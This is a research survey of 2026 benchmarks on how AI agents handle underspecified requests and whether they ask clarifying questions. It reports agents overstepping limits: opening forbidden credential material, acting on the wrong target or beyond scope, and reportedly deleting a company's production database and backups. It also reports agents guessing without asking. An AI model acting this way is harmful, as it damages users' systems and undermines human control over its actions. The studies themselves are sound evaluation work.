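*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of a simple task in which the agent has access to a text file. The full version tells the agent to count the lines in the file and submit the count as a single integer. It also explains what counts as a line, names the tool for submitting the answer, and lists material the agent must not open. The second version asks only for "a suitable summary" of the file. The third names the file and repeats the restrictions but doesn't say what the agent should do.

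The goal is ambiguous in the second version, because a line count, a word count and a paragraph about the contents could all be suitable summaries. In the third version, the goal is missing. The scoring doesn't change, so only the line count passes. A good paragraph fails even though it is a sensible reading of the request. A low score therefore shows that the user would not have received what she wanted, but not that the agent reasoned badly.

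### Unclear goals, context and constraints

AM-Bench contains 48 tasks, 28 of them adapted from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and 20 from Harness-Bench. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has a full version and six altered ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Context covers the inputs, sources and practical details the agent needs, and constraints cover what it may open or change. The three categories roughly match the three gaps in the manager's message about the sales figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the altered versions, and the researchers reviewed them.

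Huang and colleagues tested five models: two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software around a model that manages its context, tools and action loop. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Each run is scored on completion and compliance. To pass on completion, the agent must produce the right output or final state and take certain steps along the way. To pass on compliance, it must not open or change anything that the full version of the task forbids. A run succeeds only if it passes both. The table gives the averages and the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The fifth column is an estimate, explained below.

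| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | 106.9 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% | 126.7 |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% | 119.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 181.1 |
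| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% | 166.0 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% | 125.9 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 138.1 |

When the goal was unclear, agents mostly failed by not finishing the intended task. With the goal missing, 80.0% of runs broke no rule but left the task incomplete. Under METR's formula, with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, a fall from 76.5% to 25.0% is equivalent to making the task about 14 times longer. This comparison is only illustrative because AM-Bench doesn't rate its tasks by human time.

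The repeated runs suggest that many successes with an ambiguous goal were lucky guesses. With full information, a given model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 85.0% of tasks, and in all three on 67.0%. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7% and 10.8%. An agent that had worked out the intended goal from the evidence would probably have succeeded more consistently.

Ambiguous context had a similar effect on success, but agents used about 69% more tokens than with full information. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents were finding and comparing possible sources. In a closer look at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, they found support for this explanation. The agent consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% with full information. These agents gathered information but could not reliably tell which source the user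 meant.

Completion may have fallen partly because runs are also scored on required steps. In one run on an access-log task, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a report that passed the output checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent opened a preview dashboard and skipped a required call that lists the available tools. The full version of a sales-report task tells the agent to make the listing call first, while the two versions with unclear context omit that instruction. If the scoring requires the call in those versions too, some agents will have failed for skipping a step that they weren't told about and that made no difference to the report.

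The ranking of models also changed. With full information, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 84% of the time and GLM-5.3 about 69%, averaged over harnesses. But across the six altered versions, GLM-5.3 did better, averaging 23.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 17.0%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had the lowest success rate of the five models with full information and the highest when the goal was missing. The harness mattered as well. GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest average of any model and harness combination on the altered versions, at 30.6%, while GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.9% in the same harness.

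These reversals show that a ranking on fully specified tasks may not hold when information is missing. They don't show which model has better judgement, because the two GPT models fell in the ranking mainly by leaving more tasks unfinished, and AM-Bench gives no credit for stopping when that is sensible.

### No replies and a five-minute limit

Agents in AM-Bench could ask questions, but nobody replied. If an agent stopped to request the missing goal, the run counted as incomplete, even if the request was sensible. This affects the versions with a missing goal most, because agents asked for information in 31.8% of those runs, compared with between 4.9% and 15.6% of runs in the other altered versions.

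Huang and colleagues estimate how much more often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. They replace the result of every run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full task. This assumes that the user would have supplied everything missing and that the agent would then have done as well as if it had known from the start. Even so, success stays below 37% in all six altered versions. Answers would have recovered about 38% of the lost success when the goal was missing, and between 4% and 17% in the other five versions.

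The estimate covers only questions that agents asked without being told they would get a reply. Agents that expected an answer might have asked more often, so the result does not show how well these models could do with a responsive user.

Every run also had a 300-second time limit. With ambiguous context, 9.5% of runs timed out, compared with 3.9% with full information. Excluding all runs that timed out changes the success rates little, to 79.2% with full information, 30.8% with ambiguous context and 26.1% with an ambiguous goal. A more serious problem is that the limit restricts AM-Bench to short jobs, so it cannot show whether an agent with several hours would eventually find the missing facts or keep building on a wrong assumption.

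### Breaking limits that nobody stated

With the constraints missing, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full information, but no run counted as a success because every run that finished had also done something the full version forbids. The wording of the tasks explains part of this result, which looks like the most alarming in AM-Bench.

In one task, the agent must find three times for a customer meeting across time zones and draft the invitation. The full request forbids opening protected profiles or validation packets, and the packet tool's description warns that it exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints omits both the prohibition and the warning. Instead, the request tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the tool offers "the complete validation packet for this task".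 An agent that opens the packet is doing what the request suggests, but the scoring counts it as a violation.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this version removes the prohibition and also encourages the agent to check the material. Their instructions for drafting the altered versions allow such encouragement, so other tasks besides the meeting one are probably affected. The 0.0% is therefore partly a result of how the requests were written. It measures what happens when a request points an agent towards restricted material and omits the restriction, and it is weak evidence of how agents behave when a limit is only left unmentioned.

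The researchers score undisclosed limits because they treat the user's full intention as the standard in every version, which is a reasonable way to measure whether the user's interests were protected. In keeping with this standard, they advise users to state first what an agent may access, and not to rely on the agent to infer these limits from the goal.

Two findings hold up despite the objection. First, agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the request stated the limits, so the violations came from what the agents had been told, not from a general disregard for rules. Second, a check of the finished work can miss the violations entirely. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote twelve reports for the access-log task in two harnesses, half with the constraints stated in full and half with them ambiguous. All twelve files were byte-for-byte identical, although the agent broke the access rules in five of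 the runs.

Compliance was in between, at 46.6%, across all tasks with ambiguous constraints. In this version of the meeting task, the request still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of submitting the work, which misleadingly suggests that they are safe to use. Real software often has unhelpful labels too, so this version may be the more realistic test of the two.

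### Acting on the wrong target

In 2026 an AI coding agent working on a test environment at the software company PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as an example of an intended limit that the instructions did not enforce. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, measures how often agents cross such limits.

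It has 69 families of tasks in software operations, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. They then varied three features of the request:

- **Intent:** four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one with signs that the agent may be working on a live system.
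- **Target:** four levels, from the full name of one object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- **Blast radius:** two levels, depending on whether a mistake would stay in a contained area or spread through a shared or live system.

All the combinations give 32 versions of each task, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The environment and the correct action are the same in every version of a task. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the wrong object, did more than the task required (for instance, by using a command that also affects other people's files), or both.

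Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4 in five combinations with the harnesses OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. The agents could execute commands without anyone's approval. They crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8% because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. The first range better indicates how often a user would experience a violation on these prompts, while the second better indicates how far a user could trust an action the agent had taken.

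| Feature of the request | Agent acted (all runs) | Correct and within scope (runs with action) | Wrong target (runs with action) | Beyond scope (runs with action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target clearest | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent clearest | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
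| Shared or live system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

An unclear target increased violations the most. Agents crossed a boundary in about 23% of all runs with the clearest target and about 54% with the vaguest (calculated by multiplying the share of runs with an action by the share of those actions that crossed a boundary). Agents became somewhat less likely to act as the target became less clear, but not nearly enough to offset the increase in wrong choices when they did act. The potential for damage made almost no difference, although in theory an agent should need more confidence before acting when a mistake would do more harm.

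The objection that a benchmark measures guessing is weaker here than it is against AM-Bench's missing constraints. When several objects fit "the old one", an agent cannot be expected to know which one the user meant, so a low rate of correct actions is unsurprising. But the agent could always avoid a violation by stopping or asking, since neither counts as crossing a boundary. The agents guessed anyway, which is a stronger reason to criticise their behaviour than a failure to guess correctly.

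How often the agent went beyond the permitted scope also depended on the type of task, from 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing work items to 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls, which can change the whole system even when the request concerns one part of it. They describe the infrastructure result as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it rests on few task families.

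The researchers also concede that they accept only one correct action per task, so an agent may occasionally fail for choosing a defensible alternative. They respond that each task follows a documented case and that anyone can inspect the rules. Because real workplaces supply context and human approval that the test leaves out, they treat the results as a stress test of unsupervised agents, not a forecast of how often incidents would occur. The choice of models also limits the results, because two of the three are small and newer systems have overtaken them.

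### When somebody can answer

Neither of these benchmarks shows what happens after an agent asks a question and receives an answer. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), a procedure for removing information from tasks in existing benchmarks. They ran agents on the altered tasks with and without a simulated user.

It works in three stages. First, a language model breaks a request into separate details and classifies each as part of the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. The model also rates how much a wrong value would matter and how easily an agent could guess the right one, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A detail's priority is the first rating multiplied by one minus the second. An essential output filename that nobody could guess has a priority of 1. An equally essential input file that the agent might find by listing the folder has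 a priority of 0.5.

Second, the model rewrites the request with one or two of these details deleted or made vaguer. One spreadsheet task is to colour the header cells sky blue, with the exact colour code given, and to centre all values horizontally. If the colour is deleted, the instruction is only to change the colour of the headers. A vaguer version replaces sky blue with "a specific shade of blue", and a generic one replaces it with "an appropriate color".

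Third, agents attempt each altered task several times, and the researchers classify it by the results. A task is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if at least one attempt succeeds but the results differ, and benign if all attempts reach the same successful result. The researchers discard altered tasks that have become different but complete tasks. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users.

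Pu and colleagues released 285 task variants, each made by deleting part of an existing task. They took 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on tools from many services, and 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software company. The other 100 came from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. The scores below are pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

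| Source and model | Full request | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask | Attempts in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47.0% | 78.0% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46.0% | 72.0% | 63% |
| MCP-Atlas: GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42.0% | 74.0% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas: Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44.0% | 65.0% | 50% |
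| TheAgentCompany: Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | 31.8% | 38.9% | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany: Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 31.7% | 36.5% | 18% |
| TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 87% |
| TheAgentCompany: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 79% |
| TheAgentCompany: Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 31.8% | 36.0% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3% | 69.0% | 73.0% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 69.0% | 91.0% | 81% |
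| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 0% |

The MCP-Atlas results are the easiest to interpret because each variant comes from a different task. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tasks but only 47% of the altered ones. When it could ask questions, it solved 78% of the altered tasks, recovering somewhat more than half of the loss. TheAgentCompany's 85 variants come from only 13 tasks, so the scores on the original and altered tasks average over different mixes of work.

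On MCP-Atlas, the simulated user could give only information from the original request and had to say it was unsure about anything else. The agents also received a warning in their instructions that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The recovery therefore shows what agents can do after such a warning, but it doesn't measure how often they would detect a gap without one.

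Changing the prompting method did not make up for the missing details. On the outcome-critical variants from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 scored between 0% and 5.3% under four prompting methods when it had nobody to ask. It scored 0% under the two methods that told it to plan or to review its own work. With the simulated user available, it scored about 18% under those two, slightly more than under the simpler methods. More careful planning seems to have helped only when the agent could get the missing details.

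Pu and colleagues also varied how disruptive an interruption seemed. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was sitting with it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, the agent asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average score for partial progress was 39.3% without a user, 25.6 percentage points higher with the supervisor, and 16.7 points higher with the executive.

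The extra 142 questions to the supervisor added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, compared with about 0.13 for each question to the executive. The agent asked the most questions on outcome-critical tasks with the supervisor (0.99 per attempt) and the fewest on benign tasks with the executive (0.22), as the value of information predicts. The agent asked less when told that asking had a downside, but asking less also lowered its score.

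Some of the shortfall came from poor questions. A second language model reviewed the attempts in which agents had asked something. It flagged badly targeted questions in 35% to 47% of these attempts, depending on the agent, and in 53% to 68% of those that failed. It found fewer cases of agents getting the right answer and then failing to use it. These labels come from one language model, so they are better evidence of the broad pattern than of exact rates.

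### How much of the fall comes from selection?

LHAW sorts its variants by whether agents fail them, then reports agents' scores on them. Pu and colleagues made half of the MCP-Atlas variants outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14%, 73% and 90% on the three groups, which gives its overall score of 47%. With equal numbers of each, it would have scored 59%. The average drop in score therefore depends on the mix the researchers chose, and it cannot be used to estimate how much worse agents do on a typical incomplete request.

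The SWE-Bench Pro results show an even stronger effect. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the 34 divergent and 35 benign ones. The definitions would produce exactly these scores if the variants had been sorted using GPT-5.2's own attempts. Its 69% would then be the share of variants classed as divergent or benign. On the divergent variants, it scored 100% with information removed and 84% with the full request, which is hard to explain except by selection or chance.

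Other models did much better on the same outcome-critical variants, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 45% of them without asking anyone. "Outcome-critical" on SWE-Bench Pro therefore seems to mean that certain attempts failed, not that the task was impossible without the missing detail. GPT-5.2's 22-point gain from asking is also less impressive than it looks, because the tasks were chosen for earlier failures, and retrying them without asking would probably have produced some successes.

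Task selection also affects the starting scores. On MCP-Atlas, the researchers kept only tasks that three reference models had each solved at least once in three attempts, so those models started at 100% by design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not reference models, started at 87% and 93% and still lost 48 and 49 points when details were removed. The selection rule therefore explains only a small part of the drop.

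Pu and colleagues chose solvable tasks so that a failure on the altered version would reflect missing information rather than an inability to do the work. They sort the altered tasks by results because the wording alone may not show whether a gap matters in practice. They report each group separately and say that most of the drop in performance occurs in the outcome-critical group.

The records for TheAgentCompany suggest that the final sampling made this part of the benchmark easier rather than exaggerating the problem. The procedure generated 233 variants, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Excluding the new tasks, outcome-critical variants made up 68% of those generated but only 47% of those kept for the final benchmark. However, the procedure had already favoured removing details that seemed important and hard to guess.

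LHAW's strongest evidence is the recovery on MCP-Atlas, which shows that the agents could do the work but lacked the facts. On the outcome-critical variants, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 14% to 70% when it could ask the user questions, and GPT-5.2's rose from 14% to 76%. Both conditions used the same selection of variants, so selection cannot explain most of the difference. The warning that agents received along with access to the user may explain some of it, but a warning alone would not supply a missing filename or date.

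AM-Bench supports the same conclusion without sorting its task variants by whether agents failed on them. Every task has all six altered versions, and each kind of alteration lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. However, Huang and colleagues designed the versions so that tools would not supply what the request left out. Their results therefore show that agents fail when essential information is missing and hard to recover, but they don't show how often real requests are like that.

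### Do people leave out what the benchmarks remove?

None of the three benchmarks compares its gaps with those in a sample of real requests. Language models drafted the altered versions in LHAW and AM-Bench, and some of the results are odd. After LHAW deletes the words "horizontally centered" from the spreadsheet task, the agent is asked to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells". Only a person with a preference about alignment would write that sentence, and they would probably state the preference. An agent might take the strange wording as a sign that something is missing, or ignore it as a mistake.

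Other gaps are more natural but may be easy to fill. One of LHAW's payroll tasks originally told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from attendance data and salary rates. The altered version omits that instruction but still asks for a payroll file with columns for names and total earnings, so a colleague would have little trouble working out what to do. People may often leave things out because the rest of the message makes them obvious, whereas LHAW tends to remove details that its first stage rates as hard to guess.

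People also forget to mention details that nobody else could infer, and they give vague instructions without noticing. Whether a detail is missing or vague can change the result considerably. Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany and found a success rate of 29.6% when they deleted details and 19.2% when they replaced them with vague language. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" can lead an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a missing detail may be easier to notice.

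In AM-Bench, by contrast, success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether the information concerned goals, context or constraints. LHAW deletes only one or two details from a request, while AM-Bench's missing-goal versions remove the whole purpose of the task. An agent can sometimes infer a missing detail from context, but it has much less to work from when the request doesn't state a purpose.

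Performance also depends on the kind of information that is missing. About a dozen of the MCP-Atlas variants in LHAW lacked context, which in that benchmark means background such as jargon, business rules or the intended recipient. Models solved 75% to 92% of these, compared with 31% to 49% of the variants that lacked part of the goal, a constraint or an input. Models may be able to fill in missing context more easily from general knowledge, although a dozen cases are too few to be sure.

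Pu and colleagues plan to check their procedure against ambiguous tasks written by people. They note that LHAW alters only the request, so agents can sometimes find the missing detail by searching their environment. Until someone measures what users actually omit, the expected loss on an ordinary request could lie almost anywhere within the range LHAW reports. For Claude Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, that range runs from 10 percentage points on the benign variants to 86 on the outcome-critical ones.

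## Do agents know when to ask, and can they be taught to?

In LHAW, agents recovered part of what they lost to missing details when they could ask a simulated user, but they also received a warning that something might be missing. Without a warning, an agent has to notice the gap, ask a question that fills it, and then use the answer. Suppose the manager wanted revenue after refunds and the agent sends the board revenue before refunds. The agent may never have noticed that "the numbers" had two readings. It may have asked whether she had any preferences for the report and learned only that she likes bar charts. Or it may have received the right answer and left the formula in its script unchanged. The finished report looks the same in each case, so an evaluation has to observe each step separately to find which one failed.

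### Noticing, asking and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had chosen partly because they were clear. GPT-4o wrote a shorter, vaguer version of each issue that kept the technical terms but dropped much of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Agents worked in three settings: with the full issue, with the short version and nobody to ask, and with the short version and a simulated user. The simulated user had the full issue, answered only from its text, and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information. It also knew which files needed to change.

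All six models solved more issues when they could ask questions than when they had only the short version of each issue. The largest gain was 74% over the score without questions, which would take an agent from 20 issues solved in 100 to about 35. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

These gains don't show whether agents notice that information is missing, because the instructions required them to ask. Without that requirement, they went ahead on most issues without asking anything. The researchers tested noticing separately by giving each agent either the full or the short version of an issue and recording whether it asked anything in its first three turns. An agent that never asks scores 50% on this test. The researchers used three instructions: the neutral one told the agent that it could ask if anything was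 unclear, the moderate one told it to check that it had everything before proceeding, and the strong one told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Accuracy: neutral | Accuracy: moderate | Accuracy: strong | Short issues with no question (neutral → strong) | Full issues with a needless question (neutral → strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 44% → 18% | 8% → 3% |
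| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 81% → 10% | 0% → 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 31% → 94% | 30% → 4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 97% → 66% | 0% → 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 57% → 6% | 46% → 93% |

For most models, the wording of the instruction had more effect on how often they asked than on how well they told complete issues from incomplete ones. Llama asked about nearly everything under the strong instruction, DeepSeek asked less as encouragement increased, and Qwen never asked. Only Sonnet 4 became less likely both to ask about complete issues and to miss incomplete ones.

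The test was also fairly easy because a short issue with no code and no error message looks different from a full one, so an agent could respond to the style without working out what was missing. The researchers found that vague issues written by people contained more concrete technical detail than their short ones, which might make the gaps in real issues harder to spot. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a baseline rather than a description of current agents.

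The models' questions varied in quality. Llama asked an average of 2.6 questions per issue, some as general as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that the person reporting a bug would not know. Qwen asked about six questions per issue and Sonnet 4 about four, but both obtained a similar amount of new information, measured by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the task's text.

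Whether agents used the answers is harder to establish. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%, although they extracted almost the same amount of information. But each model reached a similar share of its own score on the full issues, up to about 80%, so the difference probably reflects coding skill more than use of the answers. Qwen more clearly failed to use what it was told, since it often searched the code for the files to change after the simulated user had named them.

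### Gaps that appear during the work

The gaps in Ambig-SWE are present from the first message. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) argue in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that this is true of most earlier tests, which also usually contain only one gap per task. They count among these QuestBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether models can ask the right question in a reasoning problem. HiL-Bench instead spreads several gaps through each task so that the agent comes across them as it works.

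HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half questions that the agent must answer by writing a database query. Annotators gave each task three to five blockers, which are gaps that prevent the agent from completing the task correctly until someone supplies the answer. Of the 1,131 blockers, about 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

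The agent cannot find or guess the answers, because annotators rejected any blocker with an obvious default, such as three retries after a failed connection, and stored the answers where only a tool called ask_human can reach them. A language model behind the tool compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one, the tool returns the exact answer; otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve only one blocker.

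To check that the blockers become apparent during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It asked about 11% of the blockers, down from 61% with access. It did best on contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

The researchers score the questions with Ask-F1, which combines two rates:

- **Precision (P):** the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker.
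- **Recall (R):** the share of the blockers that the agent asks about.

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent cannot get a high score by asking about everything. The paper gives the example of an agent that asks 50 questions, four of which address four of a task's five blockers. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. An ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%.

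The success rates in the table below are pass@3, as in LHAW. The last column is an estimate of what recall alone would predict, and the next subsection explains this estimate.

| Tasks and model | Success with full information | Success when the agent must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Success predicted from recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36% |
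| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 33% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 0.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 7% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 8% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 3% |
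| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 2% |

The paper's text gives the best results with questions as 38% and 12%, but both results tables give about 39% and 9%.

As with LHAW, the choice of tasks affects how far scores fall. HiL-Bench includes only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking and that at least one model could usually solve when given all the answers. The scores therefore show how agents handle gaps that only a question can fill, and they don't estimate how far scores would fall on ordinary requests. The agents also had some help, because their instructions said that a knowledgeable person was available and told them to ask when they could not resolve something themselves, according to Scale Labs' web page *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

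A language model also sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The two GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs, and having somebody to ask changed this very little. In one run, GPT-5.4 had a document stating that a database column did not exist, but it wrote a query using that column. Trinh and colleagues say Claude instead detects that it is stuck and submits an answer anyway. Their main figure for this is 45% of one category of failures, but that is only nine of 20 database runs. Claude had nobody to ask in those runs. When it had somebody to ask, the count was eight out of 20.

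### Why partial recall costs so much

Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks but solved only 39% of the tasks in three attempts, because the agent must resolve every blocker to succeed and each task has about four. If the agent had a 61.2% chance of asking about each blocker, independently of the others, it would ask about all four in 0.612⁴ = 14% of attempts. It would then succeed at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the actual 39%.

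By the same calculation, an agent with 80% recall would find all four blockers in 41% of attempts, and one with 90% recall would find them in 66%.

The estimate works reasonably well for Gemini and for the software tasks, which have 3.55 blockers on average. But it predicts 1% for GPT-5.4 on the database tasks, where the actual figure is 17.3%, so the blockers cannot have been independent for that model. It probably asked about all or nearly all of them in a few tasks and hardly any in the rest. If it had found every blocker in 22.7% of the tasks and none in the others, its recall would be the same and it could have solved up to 22.7% of the tasks. Lucky guesses may also have contributed, since the selection rule allowed tasks that agents passed up to 5% of the time without asking. Luck could account for almost all of GPT-5.3-Codex's 5.3% score.

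So agents with the same average recall can behave very differently. An agent that finds some of the blockers in every task may complete fewer tasks than an agent with lower recall that occasionally finds them all.

### Newer models

The top score on HiL-Bench has risen since the benchmark came out in April 2026, when Opus 4.6 led with 24% across both kinds of task. By October, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These scores appear to be pass@3, like the earlier ranking. If they are, and if blockers are independent, a score near 80% implies recall of at least 79%, compared with 49% for Opus 4.6.

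It is hard to tell how much of this is a general improvement in judgement. Two thirds of the tasks and the scoring method are public, so developers can train on very similar problems. The results are also weak evidence of how often an agent would ask on its own initiative, because every task has gaps and the instructions encourage questions.

OpenAI claims in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI gives no figure for this, but Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Astra and eight other models on incomplete requests in *PersonaCUABench*. A language model rewrote the requests for 74 web tasks, such as comparing products or sending a job offer, as different people might phrase them, and then answered the agents' questions in character. Average completion fell from 68.9% with the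 original requests to 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

Agents in this test could ask up to five questions per run, but they asked 609 in total, or roughly one for every five runs. Only 24% of those questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Asking more would probably not have been enough, because in 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on something the user did mention and got it wrong. Requiring Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss either.

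High success rates can also hide agents' failure to notice that a request is ambiguous. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents choose items on websites using images from the user's point of view, and 28 of the tasks need clarification. For each successful run, the researchers checked whether the agent had known which item the user meant before selecting it. A model they call Terra succeeded on 23 of the 28 tasks, but in 20 of those runs at least two items still fitted the request when it made its choice. The same was true of 18 of Gemini's 21 successful runs.

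### What the training rewarded

Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to ask by training Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a higher reward. The model gained 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each attempt, it also received a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the blockers it had found. It received no reward for completing the task.

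The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision and recall improved, as did the share of tasks solved, which was not part of the reward. Each version also improved on the kind of task it had not been trained on, though by less than on the kind it had. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it cannot resolve by itself.

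The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every task in training and testing had three to five blockers, so the model could have improved by learning to assume that something is always missing. That assumption would also transfer from databases to software, and it would lead the model to ask unnecessary questions when nothing is missing. Ruling out this explanation would require some tasks with nothing missing, which Ambig-SWE included when it tested whether models notice missing information.

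The reward also favours speculative questions. In a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new one adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total. A miss subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%. Precision still rose, which suggests that the model did not simply learn to ask as many questions as it could without lowering its expected reward.

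Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took a different approach with CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. It reads a software issue and asks all its questions at once, before a separate coding agent starts work with the answers. To find out which kinds of missing information matter most, the researchers first removed different kinds from 700 versions of software issues, which lowered the coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated each kind's contribution using Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among several factors. Error messages ranked highest, though the margins of error overlapped.

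CLARITI's reward had four equal parts:

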